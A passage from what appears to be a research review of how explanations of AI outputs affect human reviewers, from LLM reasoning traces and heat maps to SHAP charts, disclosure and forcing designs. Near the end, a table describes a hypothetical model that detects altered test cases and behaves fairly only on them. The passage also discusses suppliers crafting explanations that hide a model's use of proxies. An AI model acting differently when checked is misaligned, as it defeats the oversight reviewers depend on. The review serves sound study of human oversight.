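| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6 | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21 | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15 | 43.6% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues define *false trust* as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If W is the number of wrong answers people accept and R the number of right ones, then

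$$\text{false trust} = \frac{W}{W+R}$$

False trust was highest, at 47.3%, in the group that saw answers without explanations. This contradicts the paper's claim that reasoning traces and post hoc explanations "significantly increased false trust" compared with seeing only the answer. The researchers acknowledge the result in a footnote and attribute it to people's limited knowledge, which left them unable to tell right answers from wrong ones.

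The paper's other main claim is that these explanations make people accept answers regardless of whether they are correct. This is partly true of the one-sided explanation, which raised acceptance of wrong answers by 3.8 points and of right answers by 13.6. It isn't true of the reasoning trace, which raised acceptance of right answers by 14.6 points and left acceptance of wrong ones almost unchanged.

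False trust is also a poor measure of how well people catch errors, because it falls when they accept more right answers. The one-sided explanation has lower false trust than the answer alone, even though people who read it accept more wrong answers. When reviewers serve as a safeguard, the share of wrong answers they accept matters more. False trust also depends on how often the AI is right. If it were right 90% of the time and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment, false trust for the one-sided explanation would drop from 43.9% to about 8%, even though reviewers would be no better at spotting errors.

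#### How much five groups of 25 can show

The results section contains no significance tests or confidence intervals. The percentages imply the counts, and two of the percentages fit groups of 24 people instead of 25. The answer-only group accepted 52 of 96 wrong answers, and the group with the one-sided explanation accepted 58 of 100. Treating each judgement as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −10 to +18 percentage points. The results are therefore compatible with the explanation either helping people reject wrong answers or doing serious harm.

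The drop from 54.2% to 46.9% for arguments on both sides is just as uncertain (p ≈ 0.3). Each group made 96 judgements of wrong answers, but a study would need about 730 in each group, or roughly 180 people, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size.

The best-supported effect in the experiment is that explanations made people more willing to accept correct answers. Acceptance rose by about 15 points with the reasoning trace (p ≈ 0.03) and 14 points with the one-sided explanation (p ≈ 0.04). Even these results are shaky, because each person gave several judgements and there are many possible comparisons between five groups.

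This doesn't contradict the headline experiment, which had more than ten times as many people in each group. The tasks also differed. A false explanation of a headline can include an invented fact that nobody can check on the spot, while a high school graduate may be able to follow the steps in an explanation of a physics problem and doubt them.

#### The most helpful explanation came from a different model

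After each problem, people said whether the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes most often for the one-sided explanations, at 83.0%, compared with 56.5% for the reasoning traces. But a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the one-sided explanations after R1 had answered and without access to R1's reasoning, so they could not have described how R1 worked.

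People also accepted answers more often when they found the trace helpful (86.7%) than when they found it unhelpful (35.6%), but their judgements were less often correct (55.8% versus 66.7%). Most of the answers whose traces people found unhelpful were wrong, so a confusing trace may be a useful warning sign, which a tidier summary could remove. People distinguished right from wrong answers slightly better with the full trace than with the summary, which gives this idea some support, but the difference is too small to be sure.

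Explanations don't seem to have harmed the judgement of the people with the least knowledge. Among those who said they couldn't solve a problem, 46.7% of judgements were correct with the answer alone, compared with 51.2% to 58.9% with the various explanations.

### Arguing both sides

Palod and colleagues recommend showing arguments for and against an answer. They state that this was the only format with which people accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones than people who saw just the answer. But their table shows that people who saw a summary of the trace also did better on both counts, accepting 66.0% of right answers and 51.0% of wrong ones. People who saw the full trace told right answers from wrong ones as well as those who saw the two-sided arguments, and both groups had an overall accuracy of 60.4%.

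Two-sided arguments led to the lowest acceptance of wrong answers, 11 points below the one-sided explanation, but they also lowered acceptance of right answers by 6 points. Some of the benefit may come from making people more doubtful about everything. Palod and colleagues cite a study by Bo and others that tested several ways to reduce reliance on language models. These methods reduced over-reliance but did not make people's reliance more appropriate overall.

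The arguments against an answer can also have little substance. In the example that Palod and colleagues print, the model had correctly solved an integral. The argument against its answer listed mistakes that someone might make, such as misapplying a symmetry rule or forgetting a factor of one half, but didn't identify any in the solution. The same doubts would apply to almost any answer to the problem. A reader who can't do the calculation can't tell this list from a real objection.

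A stronger version would have someone argue seriously for a different answer. Fan and colleagues cite research by Khan and others in which two language models debated a question, and people could identify errors even in tasks beyond their expertise. A debate rewards finding the actual flaw in the other side's case, whereas a single model asked for pros and cons can give generic doubts.

### Sources and contradictions

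Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues studied general-knowledge questions in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). According to the summary by Palod and colleagues, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, which agrees with the headline experiment. Sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, as did inconsistencies in the explanation. The effect of inconsistencies resembles Danry and colleagues' result for invalid logic. In both cases, people seem to have found wrong answers less convincing because they noticed that the reasoning was flawed.

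The result for sources seems to conflict with the MMLU experiment, where references and statistics were among the features that most increased trust in wrong answers. The difference is probably whether readers can check the sources. A source that they can open and compare with the answer may reveal that the answer is wrong. In the MMLU experiment, Llama 3.3 wrote the references as part of its argument for an answer it had been told to defend, so for most readers they were only a sign of authority. Fan and colleagues propose that software should check every citation and figure in an explanation and mark the ones it can't verify, but they haven't tested whether people would pay attention to the marks.

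## Does expertise protect reviewers from misleading explanations?

Expertise protects reviewers only to a limited extent. People who know the right answer in a particular case can often reject a wrong output, even if it comes with a plausible explanation. Knowledge of the subject or of machine learning protects people much less, and subject knowledge may even make a false explanation more convincing.

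A radiologist has subject knowledge, such as what pneumonia looks like on an X-ray. A data scientist may know nothing about lungs but a lot about how models work and how to read a chart of SHAP scores. Knowledge of the case means knowing the answer to the question on the screen, which a birdwatcher might know for one photo but not the next. The law students who approved the biased bail model knew about bail but had no way to know how the model worked.

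### Doctors and heat maps

*Is Ignorance Bliss* (Han, Ektefaie and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people trust a model because its explanation is accurate or because the explanation agrees with what they already know. The researchers, including Lakkaraju, who also worked on the bail study, recruited 22 doctors from two Massachusetts hospitals and 22 computer science students. They asked them to imagine advising an organisation on which image-classification models to recommend.

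Participants first classified each image themselves, then saw a fidelity score and a heat map of the parts of the image that supposedly mattered most to the model. The score was the share of altered copies of the image on which the explanation and the model gave the same or nearly the same output. Some maps highlighted the relevant part of the image and others an irrelevant part. The score was either very high (such as 0.95) or very low (such as 0.05), and each task had one image for each combination of map type and score level. Participants rated the model from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend).

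The researchers told participants that every model was 97% accurate and that each image involved a different model, but there were no models, and the researchers had drawn the maps themselves. The main task was to tell pneumonia from a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. The table shows how much each change in the explanation raised average trust on that task.

| Change in the explanation | Doctors | Students |
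|---|---|---|
| Relevant region instead of irrelevant, high fidelity | +1.81 | +0.23 |
| Relevant region instead of irrelevant, low fidelity | +1.11 | 0 |
| High fidelity instead of low, relevant region | +0.82 | +0.32 |
| High fidelity instead of low, irrelevant region | +0.11 | +0.09 |

Doctors are right to reject a model if a high-fidelity explanation shows that it ignores the diseased part of the lung. But when fidelity is 0.05, the map reveals almost nothing about the model, so the region it highlights should not matter. Doctors still gave 1.11 points more to models whose low-fidelity maps highlighted the right region. The figures also imply that they rated a model with an inaccurate map of the right region about one point higher than a model with an accurate map of the wrong region.

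Han and colleagues conclude that lay people base their trust on fidelity and experts base theirs on agreement with prior knowledge. The evidence for the claim about experts is much stronger. On the X-rays, the students barely responded to either property. Across the two tasks that included lay people, only one of the four tests of fidelity was significant. Doctors didn't ignore fidelity completely either. The 0.82 in the table has a p-value of 0.0026, which just misses the corrected threshold for the paper's 36 tests. (The paper gives this threshold as 0.0001, but 0.05 divided by 36 is about 0.0014, and the results it marks as significant fit the larger number.)

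The doctors' preference for familiar explanations doesn't seem to come from medical training. In another task, the researchers taught the students, but not the doctors, to tell male monarch butterflies from females. The students then behaved as the doctors had with X-rays, giving models 1.5 points more for highlighting the relevant region when fidelity was high and 1.05 more when it was low. The doctors hardly reacted to whether a model highlighted that region and paid more attention to the fidelity score. So a short lesson was enough to make people judge a model by whether its explanation looked right.

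The experiment can't show whether experts notice an inaccurate explanation, because every explanation came with its fidelity score. But the doctors gave the score little weight. One wrote that a heat map that fitted the disease was "more important than any F value stats", meaning the fidelity score. Han and colleagues created this score because they knew of no single, readable measure of fidelity, so most doctors who use such a system would probably not have one.

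The paper's appendix also appears to contain a mistake. Two test statistics for the doctors' X-ray ratings (5.78 and 4.50) match those for their ratings in a butterfly task, although the average differences in trust are not the same. One pair is probably a copying error. The X-ray differences are large enough that the conclusion would probably hold after a correction, but the exact p-values are doubtful.

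### Clinicians with a biased model

A heat map can also correctly show that a model is relying on the wrong features. In a 2023 study in the medical journal JAMA, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether clinicians would use such heat maps to catch a biased model. Malcom and Smith describe one of the models in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, an article from the University of Michigan, where the study's researchers work. It predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Its heat map highlighted irrelevant features of the chest X-ray, such as low bone density, instead of signs of disease.

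The participants were 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients. Each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, with test results and X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease) was responsible. Six cases came with an AI prediction, one with advice from a hypothetical colleague, and two with neither. Three of the six AI predictions were systematically biased, according to PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024), a US government summary of the study. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

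Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was about 73%. The table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points, as reported by The Hospitalist, a trade publication for hospital doctors.

| AI model | Prediction alone | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Systematically biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered only 2.2 of the 11.3 points that clinicians lost when they saw the biased model's predictions. Suman Pal, a hospital doctor not involved in the study, noted that this was not a significant improvement. The loss came mainly from a drop in specificity, meaning that the biased predictions mostly led clinicians to diagnose diseases that patients did not have.

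Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the researchers had made the faulty explanations obvious, with the model focusing entirely on parts of the X-ray unrelated to the condition. They had expected clinicians to notice this and disregard the predictions.

This seems to conflict with Han and colleagues' result, where doctors rated models lower for highlighting an irrelevant region, but the tasks were different. Han and colleagues asked doctors to judge the model, and mainly varied the explanation. The clinicians in the JAMA study had to diagnose a patient from symptoms, laboratory results and images as well as the heat map. The cases were also hard, so many clinicians may have had no firm diagnosis of their own. The JAMA participants were general hospital clinicians, whereas Han and colleagues recruited many of their doctors from a radiology department. The JAMA researchers acknowledge that other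 clinicians might have understood the explanations better.

### Radiologists with written explanations

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested 101 US radiologists with a language model, giving each of them 20 real cases with scans. The radiologists had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience, and they typed a diagnosis instead of choosing from a list.

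A control group of 24 worked without AI. The others saw diagnoses from OpenAI's GPT-4 in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis, which the paper calls a chain of thought. The researchers left all the model's mistakes in.

Radiologists who saw the step-by-step argument were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the single diagnosis (0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps doctors spot and correct the model's errors. The table shows how often the radiologists' diagnosis matched the model's.

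| Format | Right diagnosis, correct explanation | Right diagnosis, incorrect explanation | Wrong diagnosis, correct explanation | Wrong diagnosis, incorrect explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 90.1% | 81.2% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| Ranked list of five | 87.7% | 75.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step argument | 90.8% | 94.0% | No such cases | 30.4% |

Radiologists who read the step-by-step argument accepted wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a single diagnosis (30.4% against 25.0% and 30.6%), so the argument didn't make them better at catching errors. They did follow right diagnoses more often, but the model was also right more often when it wrote out its reasoning (80% of cases against 75%). In cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, the step-by-step argument had no significant advantage.

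Errors in the explanation also did little to warn the radiologists. Those with the step-by-step argument followed correct diagnoses slightly more often when the explanation was wrong. Those with the ranked list followed wrong diagnoses more often when the explanation was also wrong. The format mattered much more than whether the explanation was correct. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses can seem complete when it isn't, so doctors stop looking for others.

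The results were similar for radiologists with more and less than 12 years in radiology, and for specialists judging cases in their own field. All of the participants were radiologists, so the study can't show whether they resisted wrong diagnoses better than lay people would have. They followed a wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time, which suggests that specialists given a single suggestion still reject most errors. They may have made some of those mistakes even without the suggestion.

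Even accurate explanations add little for specialists when the AI works reasonably well. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment with 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. The AI's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and heat maps raised it only to 88.5%, not a significant further gain. The results for skin cancer are mixed. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, explanations did not significantly improve clinicians' accuracy beyond the AI's predictions. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* describes a later experiment with 76 dermatologists, in which explanations raised accuracy from 79.9% to 82.7%, but 20 of the 76 did worse with them.

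### Data scientists and their own tools

We might expect people who build models to see through a bad explanation more easily. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) tested this with two widely used tools, the SHAP software package and a tool that displays a generalized additive model. This type of model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results, so a reader can plot everything the model does.

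The researchers first watched 11 people from a large technology company use one of the tools on a model that predicts income. They tested for six kinds of issue, either by planting problems in the data or by asking about its weaknesses. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age in the dataset, so the model's predictions jumped at 38. Four of the 11 noticed something odd about this. One participant looked at the jump and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants identified 2.5 of the six issues, yet they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

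Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. Participants had a tutorial for their tool and were asked what the axes of its charts represented. For the charts that explained a single prediction, 5.6% accurately described the axis showing each feature's score, and 54.6% didn't understand it at all. For the charts of the whole model, only 1.9% described it accurately. Many mistook the scores for the model's predictions or the labels in the data. Some expected the tools to check automatically for unfair outcomes, which neither tool can do.

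These figures may exaggerate the problem. The researchers discarded 56 of 253 responses because they contained gibberish or repeated the same text, so some of the remaining participants may also have answered carelessly. People could take part if they rated their machine learning experience as low as 3 out of 7, so not all of them were experts. But the 11 people the researchers observed in person also overestimated how well they understood the charts, and they were less likely to have been careless.

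About half of the survey participants saw manipulated charts, in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important, and vice versa. People who saw these charts were significantly less confident that the model was reasonable, but their confidence in the explanation was not significantly lower. They seem to have treated the false charts as a true account of a strange model. Few people in any group mentioned suspicions about the model or the tool.

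The manipulated charts also made no significant difference to whether people thought the model was ready to deploy. Across all groups, 18.3% rated its readiness low and 14.2% were neutral, so about two thirds favoured a model built on flawed data. Many relied on intuition from earlier projects. Others put together a story from the charts, including one person with manipulated SHAP charts who decided that the supposed link between income and features such as marriage and race "makes actual sense".

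Experience helped, but only a little. People who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately, gave lower deployment ratings, and were less confident in the explanations and the models. Kaur and colleagues call the two correlations with confidence strong, but they are −0.17 and −0.27, so experience accounts for only about 3% and 7% of the variation in confidence. The analysis was also exploratory. Individual participants varied a lot. Someone with two months of experience worried about the jump in the age chart, while someone with four years saw no red flags in a manipulated one.

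A chart that is easy to read can encourage this kind of overconfidence. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues showed 200 online participants accurate explanations of simple models, then asked about facts that the explanations did and didn't contain. Participants understood feature-importance charts more easily than counterfactual explanations, but they were more likely to draw unsupported conclusions from the charts. Those who drew these conclusions were more confident than those who recognised what the chart left out. Data scientists who expect SHAP to reveal unfair outcomes may be making a similar mistake.

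### Why a familiar explanation is convincing

Subject experts know what a good model should use, so they compare the explanation with that. This is a sensible test if the explanation accurately describes the model. Let S mean that the model is sound, U that it is unsound, and A that its explanation agrees with the expert's knowledge. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives:

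$$\frac{P(S\mid A)}{P(U\mid A)}=\frac{P(A\mid S)}{P(A\mid U)}\times\frac{P(S)}{P(U)}$$

Suppose half of all models are sound, and an honest method produces an explanation that agrees with an expert's knowledge for 90% of sound models and 10% of unsound ones. After seeing such an explanation, the expert should be 90% confident that the model is sound. A layperson can't tell which explanations agree with expert knowledge, so their confidence should stay at 50%.

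Now suppose the supplier builds the explanation to match what experts expect, and succeeds for 90% of unsound models too. The ratio P(A|S)/P(A|U) falls to 1, so the explanation is no longer evidence that the model is sound. An expert who doesn't know this will still be 90% confident, while the lay person will correctly stay at 50%. Subject knowledge makes the expert's mistake bigger because it is why the explanation seemed informative. The numbers are invented, but the doctors in Han and colleagues' experiment behaved roughly this way when they rewarded low-fidelity maps for highlighting the right part of the lung.

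Lakkaraju and Bastani built the bail explanation this way, using the law students' own lists of features. The X-ray experiment can't show whether doctors respond more to what an explanation includes or to what it leaves out, because a map of the relevant region includes what a doctor expects and leaves out what a doctor would object to.

Data scientists seem to fail for a different reason. Most of those surveyed couldn't read the charts accurately, and some trusted the tools because they were popular. Knowing how a method works is more useful for asking whether its output can be trusted at all, which the doctors mostly didn't do. But the survey suggests that few people with general machine learning experience know a particular method well enough to ask this.

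### When knowledge does help

The best evidence that expertise protects people comes from tasks where they can work out the answer themselves. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter* (2026) summarises an experiment in which people classified birds with an AI's help. Incorrect explanations made them less accurate, especially if they were non-experts. Familiarity also changes how people judge explanations. In *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts* (Ford and Keane, 2022), 96 people saw a classifier's decisions about handwritten digits, with similar examples as explanations. Their judgements of whether the classifier was right and whether the explanations helped differed greatly between familiar digits and digits from Kannada, an Indian script they did not know.

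The language-model experiments fit this pattern too. In Fan and colleagues' study, people who relied on their own knowledge trusted right answers much more than wrong ones. General expertise in AI was less useful. AI experts trusted answers less overall, with averages of 4.21 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, but that gap of 0.38 is almost the same as the gap for all participants. The experts seem to have been more sceptical but no better at telling right from wrong, although there were very few of them.

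Some familiarity with a problem can help reviewers even if they don't know the answer. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who thought they could solve a problem given more time made correct judgements 64.0% of the time when they saw arguments for and against the AI's answer.

Whether knowledge helps depends partly on what the reviewer is judging. A reviewer who knows the answer to a question can check the AI's answer against it and ignore the explanation. This doesn't work for judging a whole model, because a correct answer doesn't reveal how the model reached it. Han and colleagues analysed only the doctors who had classified all four X-rays correctly by themselves. These doctors still trusted models more when a nearly worthless explanation highlighted the right place.

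Whether expertise protects reviewers also depends on how well they know the answer. The clinicians in the JAMA study were wrong about a quarter of the time without AI, and the biased model made plausible predictions, such as pneumonia in a patient over 80 with breathing problems. A clinician who was sure the cause was heart failure could reject that prediction without the heat map, but one who was unsure needed the heat map to reveal the problem, and the accuracy figures suggest that it rarely did.

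Finally, expertise can protect reviewers only if the fault is visible in the individual case. An expert can recognize an incorrect bird label from a single case, but a biased bail model can produce risk labels that each look reasonable. An expert who checked its decisions one at a time might agree with most of them without seeing that the model treated people differently by race.

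## What helps reviewers notice that an explanation is misleading?

Reviewers are most likely to notice a hidden bias when someone tells them about it, including which permitted feature is standing in for the prohibited one. This only works if somebody already knows about the bias and is willing to disclose it. Other aids are meant to help reviewers find the problem themselves, by letting them ask questions, slowing them down, training them or helping them test the model directly. The evidence for these is weaker, and in one experiment with 306 participants, interactive explanations made people follow wrong advice more often.

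### Letting reviewers choose the questions

The law students who approved the biased bail model had read one fixed list of rules. Lakkaraju and Bastani gave the six students who weren't in the main experiment an interactive version. MUSE, the method that produced the rule lists, can also answer questions. If a judge asks how the model treats defendants of different races, MUSE gives separate rules for each race. For the simplified court model that labels everyone in group A risky, it would answer "group A: risky; everyone else: not risky", and no proxy would hide the bias.

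After exploring the model this way, one of the six students trusted it. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4% to 64%, so the true rate could be close to zero or well over half. About 8 of 9 students who saw the misleading list trusted the model, and an exact test comparing the two groups gives a p-value of about 0.01. But the test assumes that students were assigned to the groups at random, and Lakkaraju and Bastani don't say how they chose the six.

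These students also knew to ask about race and gender, because they had taken part in the vote that chose them as prohibited features. A reviewer who asked only about age could get rules that match the model closely and never mention race.

The answers also have to come from the model itself, since the misleading list contains no rule about race for reviewers to question. MUSE can give the right answer because it gets it from the model's outputs. But an adapted version of MUSE produced the misleading list, so interactive explanations offer little protection if the supplier controls the settings.

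*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested interactive explanations on a much larger group and a different task. Each of the 306 participants judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. They first decided alone, then saw the AI's advice, which was right 70% of the time, and could change their decision. One group got the advice without an explanation. Another had a dashboard with five explanation methods, including SHAP scores and a tool for changing an applicant's details to see the new prediction. The other three groups explored the same methods through a chat. One chat was scripted, another was scripted and steered people towards the features they had relied on, and the third was run by GPT-4 and accepted any question.

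| What people had besides the advice | Switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong | Kept their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong | Final accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35% | 57% | 62% | 22 min |
| Dashboard | 50% | 29% | 65% | 34 min |
| Scripted chat | 60% | 23% | 67% | 52 min |
| Steered chat | 52% | 26% | 64% | 45 min |
| GPT-4 chat | 48% | 11% | 63% | 62 min |

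Every interactive format made people significantly more likely to abandon a right answer for the AI's wrong one. Only the scripted chat significantly improved their use of good advice, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People who used the GPT-4 chat were the most likely to give up right answers, and they had a significantly poorer idea of which features influenced the model than people who used the other interactive formats.

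He and colleagues suspect an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people feel they understand a system better than they do. The ratings partly support this. People with the dashboard or a scripted chat rated the system significantly more understandable and predictable than people without explanations did, but they were worse at telling when it was wrong.

The figures for keeping a right answer are rough because the AI was wrong about only three of the ten applicants. He and colleagues added the GPT-4 group after preregistering the rest of the study, so the comparisons with it are exploratory. The loan model had no planted bias to find, so the experiment doesn't contradict the result from the six law students, who were judging a whole model and had a specific suspicion to check. But it does show that giving people more ways to explore a model can increase over-reliance when they have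 no such suspicion.

### Telling reviewers about the bias and the proxy

Goyal and colleagues tested what happens when reviewers are given reason by someone else to suspect that a model is biased. After participants had judged ten loan applications with a model that favoured men, they all learned how often it had predicted on-time repayment for each gender. They also learned about a rule of thumb, which the model failed, that the rate for the disadvantaged group should be at least 80% of the other group's.

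Some of the people who saw universities also got a chart of how strongly each college was associated with women or men. The others got only a general warning that models can discriminate through proxies, with the example of a hiring system that uses postcodes in place of race.

The table shows how people's answers changed after the disclosure. The fairness rating is how strongly they agreed, on a five-point scale, that the model was fair across genders. The approval ratio is the rate at which they approved women divided by the rate for men, so a rise toward 1 means fairer decisions. The model's own ratio was about 0.67.

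| What people saw about each applicant | What the disclosure added to the approval rates | Change in fairness rating | Change in approval ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, no explanation | Nothing | −0.29 | +0.09 |
| Gender, with explanation | Nothing | −0.01 | +0.09 |
| University, no explanation | General warning about proxies | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| University, no explanation | Link between each college and gender | −0.42* | +0.06 |
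| University, with explanation | General warning about proxies | −0.43* | +0.10* |
| University, with explanation | Link between each college and gender | −0.66* | +0.16* |

\* Statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

Disclosure helped people recognise the hidden bias, most of all when they learned which colleges were linked to women. Disclosure made little difference for people who saw gender directly, probably because those with an explanation had already noticed the bias.

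The effect on decisions is less encouraging than the table suggests. Before the disclosure, the explanation had lowered the approval ratio in the university groups by 0.10, and disclosure seems mainly to have reversed that drop. People who had both the explanation and the full disclosure made decisions only 0.03 fairer than people who had neither, and the difference was not significant. Goyal and colleagues conclude that combining explanations with disclosure helps people recognise bias but not correct it.

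Every group received the approval rates, so nobody judged the second ten applications without a disclosure. Practice could explain some of the change. The survey after the first ten applications had also asked everyone whether the model was fair across genders, which could have prompted them to look for gender bias.

Participants' comments suggest why knowing about a bias isn't enough to correct it. Some struggled to remember which universities were women's colleges. One knew that Bryn Mawr was a women's college but couldn't tell from the charts how to spot discrimination. Another saw no reason to disagree with the AI, since "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to". A reviewer deciding whether to deploy the model has an easier job, because they can reject it without working out which predictions to overturn.

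Disclosure is limited because it depends on someone being willing to make it. An auditor who has found a proxy can warn a judge about it, but a company that chose its explanation to hide the proxy won't.

### Making reviewers think before they accept an answer

Some aids change when people see the AI's answer, so they have to think about the problem themselves. Psychologists call these *cognitive forcing functions*. They come from fields such as medicine and aviation. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) lists checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" as examples.

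*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three interface designs meant to make people think about an AI's advice before accepting it. The 199 participants looked at photos of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting, low-carbohydrate one. A simulated AI suggested replacements, listed the ingredients it had recognised and gave the carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity of each option. In a quarter of cases, it failed to recognise the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and suggested replacing a different one.

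Some people saw the AI's suggestion immediately. In the forcing designs, people had to decide before seeing it, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to get it. Each person tried two of the study's designs. The table shows what they did when the AI was wrong.

| Design | Picked the right ingredient to replace | Followed the AI's wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | – |
| Suggestion and explanation shown immediately | 8% | 64% |
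| Forcing designs | 27% | 48% |

The forcing designs significantly reduced over-reliance (p = 0.003), but people who used them still did much worse on the questions the AI got wrong than people with no AI. Across all the questions, the forcing designs made no significant difference compared with showing the AI's suggestion immediately.

Buçinca and colleagues combined the three designs in their main analysis and found no significant differences between them, so their experiment can't show that deciding before seeing the AI's advice works by itself. Everyone in the loan experiment decided first, yet when the AI was wrong, people without explanations still gave up 43% of their right answers, and people with the GPT-4 chat gave up 89%. No group saw the advice immediately, so deciding first may still have helped, but it didn't prevent over-reliance.

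Forcing designs may also work less well for people who dislike effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues grouped participants by "need for cognition", or how much they enjoy such thinking. When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs helped both groups find the right ingredient to remove, but only people with a high need for cognition did significantly better on the full task, which also required choosing the best replacement. People also rated the forcing designs as more complex. The more they liked and trusted a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. A company that chooses its interface by user satisfaction would therefore tend to choose one that does less to help people catch the AI's mistakes.

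The meal experiment also let people spot the AI's mistakes, because they could compare the photo with the list of recognised ingredients and see that something was missing. The misleading bail rules contain no such clue, so a judge could study them at length and find only plausible factors. Forcing people to think should therefore help most with explanations that contain a visible error, such as an invalid argument for a wrong answer.

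### Training and warnings

Training can reduce over-reliance if it teaches people where a particular system fails. In an experiment by Chiang and Yin, cited by He and colleagues, a tutorial about an AI's limitations had this effect. But Buçinca and colleagues write that in medicine, interventions at the time of the decision have improved diagnoses more than teaching doctors about biases in advance.

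Training people to read explanations is difficult. Few of the data scientists Kaur and colleagues surveyed could read their tool's charts accurately, even after a tutorial. Teaching people the subject can also backfire. The butterfly lesson, for example, made students trust models whose heat maps looked right.

A general warning seems to do less than a specific one. Most of the law students who saw a misleading explanation approved the bail model despite the warning about correlation. In every comparison in Goyal and colleagues' experiment, the general warning about proxies had smaller effects than the list of colleges linked to women. These differences could be due to chance, but they are consistent with the bail result. The general warning leaves the reviewer to find the proxy, which the list of colleges identifies.

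### Testing the model without the explanation

A reviewer can also ignore the explanation and look at what the model does. One check is to compare the model's outcomes for different groups. Another is to change one feature of a case, such as race, and see whether the output changes. This would immediately expose the model in the neighbourhood example. The two checks catch different problems, as the table shows for four models from earlier sections.

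| Model | Comparing real outcomes by group | Changing only the group |
|---|---|---|
| Labels everyone in group A risky | Reveals a gap | Output changes |
| Uses university in place of gender | Reveals a gap | Cannot work, because gender is not an input |
| Weighs debt and income differently by group, with equal approval rates | Reveals nothing | Output changes only for some applicants |
| Detects altered cases and behaves fairly on them | Reveals a gap | May reveal nothing |

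A reviewer who uses both checks has a reasonable chance of catching all four. Neither check is enough to determine whether a model is fair, since a gap in outcomes can also come from relevant differences between groups.

Comparing outcomes also requires records of who belongs to which group, which lenders often don't have. Goyal and colleagues had to invent a gender for each applicant because their loan data, from a real lending website, didn't include one. They attribute the omission to US law, which forbids lenders from considering gender in loan decisions.

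There is little evidence on how people respond to such checks. Goyal and colleagues disclosed approval rates by group, but this alone didn't significantly change people's fairness ratings or decisions. The ratings did fall, by 0.29 points in one group of participants and by 0.21 in another that also got the general warning, so a larger study might have found an effect. The what-if tool in the loan experiment let people change an applicant's details, but He and colleagues didn't test it separately from the other four methods.

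Software can also score an explanation against the model, as AXE does in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025), but an explanation that cites a close proxy for a feature the model uses can still pass.

### Which aids have the best evidence?

Ranked by how good the evidence is that they help people notice a problem, the aids come out in roughly this order:

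1. **Disclosing the bias and its proxy.** The effect on noticing bias appeared both with and without an explanation, in an experiment with 350 people. Its effect on decisions is doubtful.
2. **Forcing people to think.** The experiment was randomised and the drop in over-reliance was clear, but it tested visible mistakes in single answers and pooled three designs.
3. **Training on a system's limitations.** It has reduced over-reliance, but on wrong advice, which is a different problem from an explanation that hides what a model uses.
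4. **Letting reviewers ask questions.** The only test with a deliberately biased model had six participants, and the much larger loan experiment found more over-reliance.
5. **Showing arguments for and against an answer.** People accepted fewer wrong answers, but the groups were too small to rule out chance.
6. **General warnings.** The one in the bail study didn't prevent the effect.

Comparing outcomes by group and changing one feature at a time are hard to rank, because their value depends mostly on logic and access to the model. They are probably still the best place to start for someone deciding whether to deploy a model like the one in the bail study, because they can reveal an undisclosed bias even if the reviewer sees nothing wrong with the explanation.

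## What can human review of explanations safeguard against?

Many reviewers cannot test a model and have only an explanation of it. Their review can catch faults that nobody has tried to hide, such as when a careless supplier submits a model whose explanation openly lists race. It gives very little protection against a supplier who controls the explanation and wants approval. The main duties of oversight and explanation in European law don't require anyone to check routinely that an explanation matches the model.

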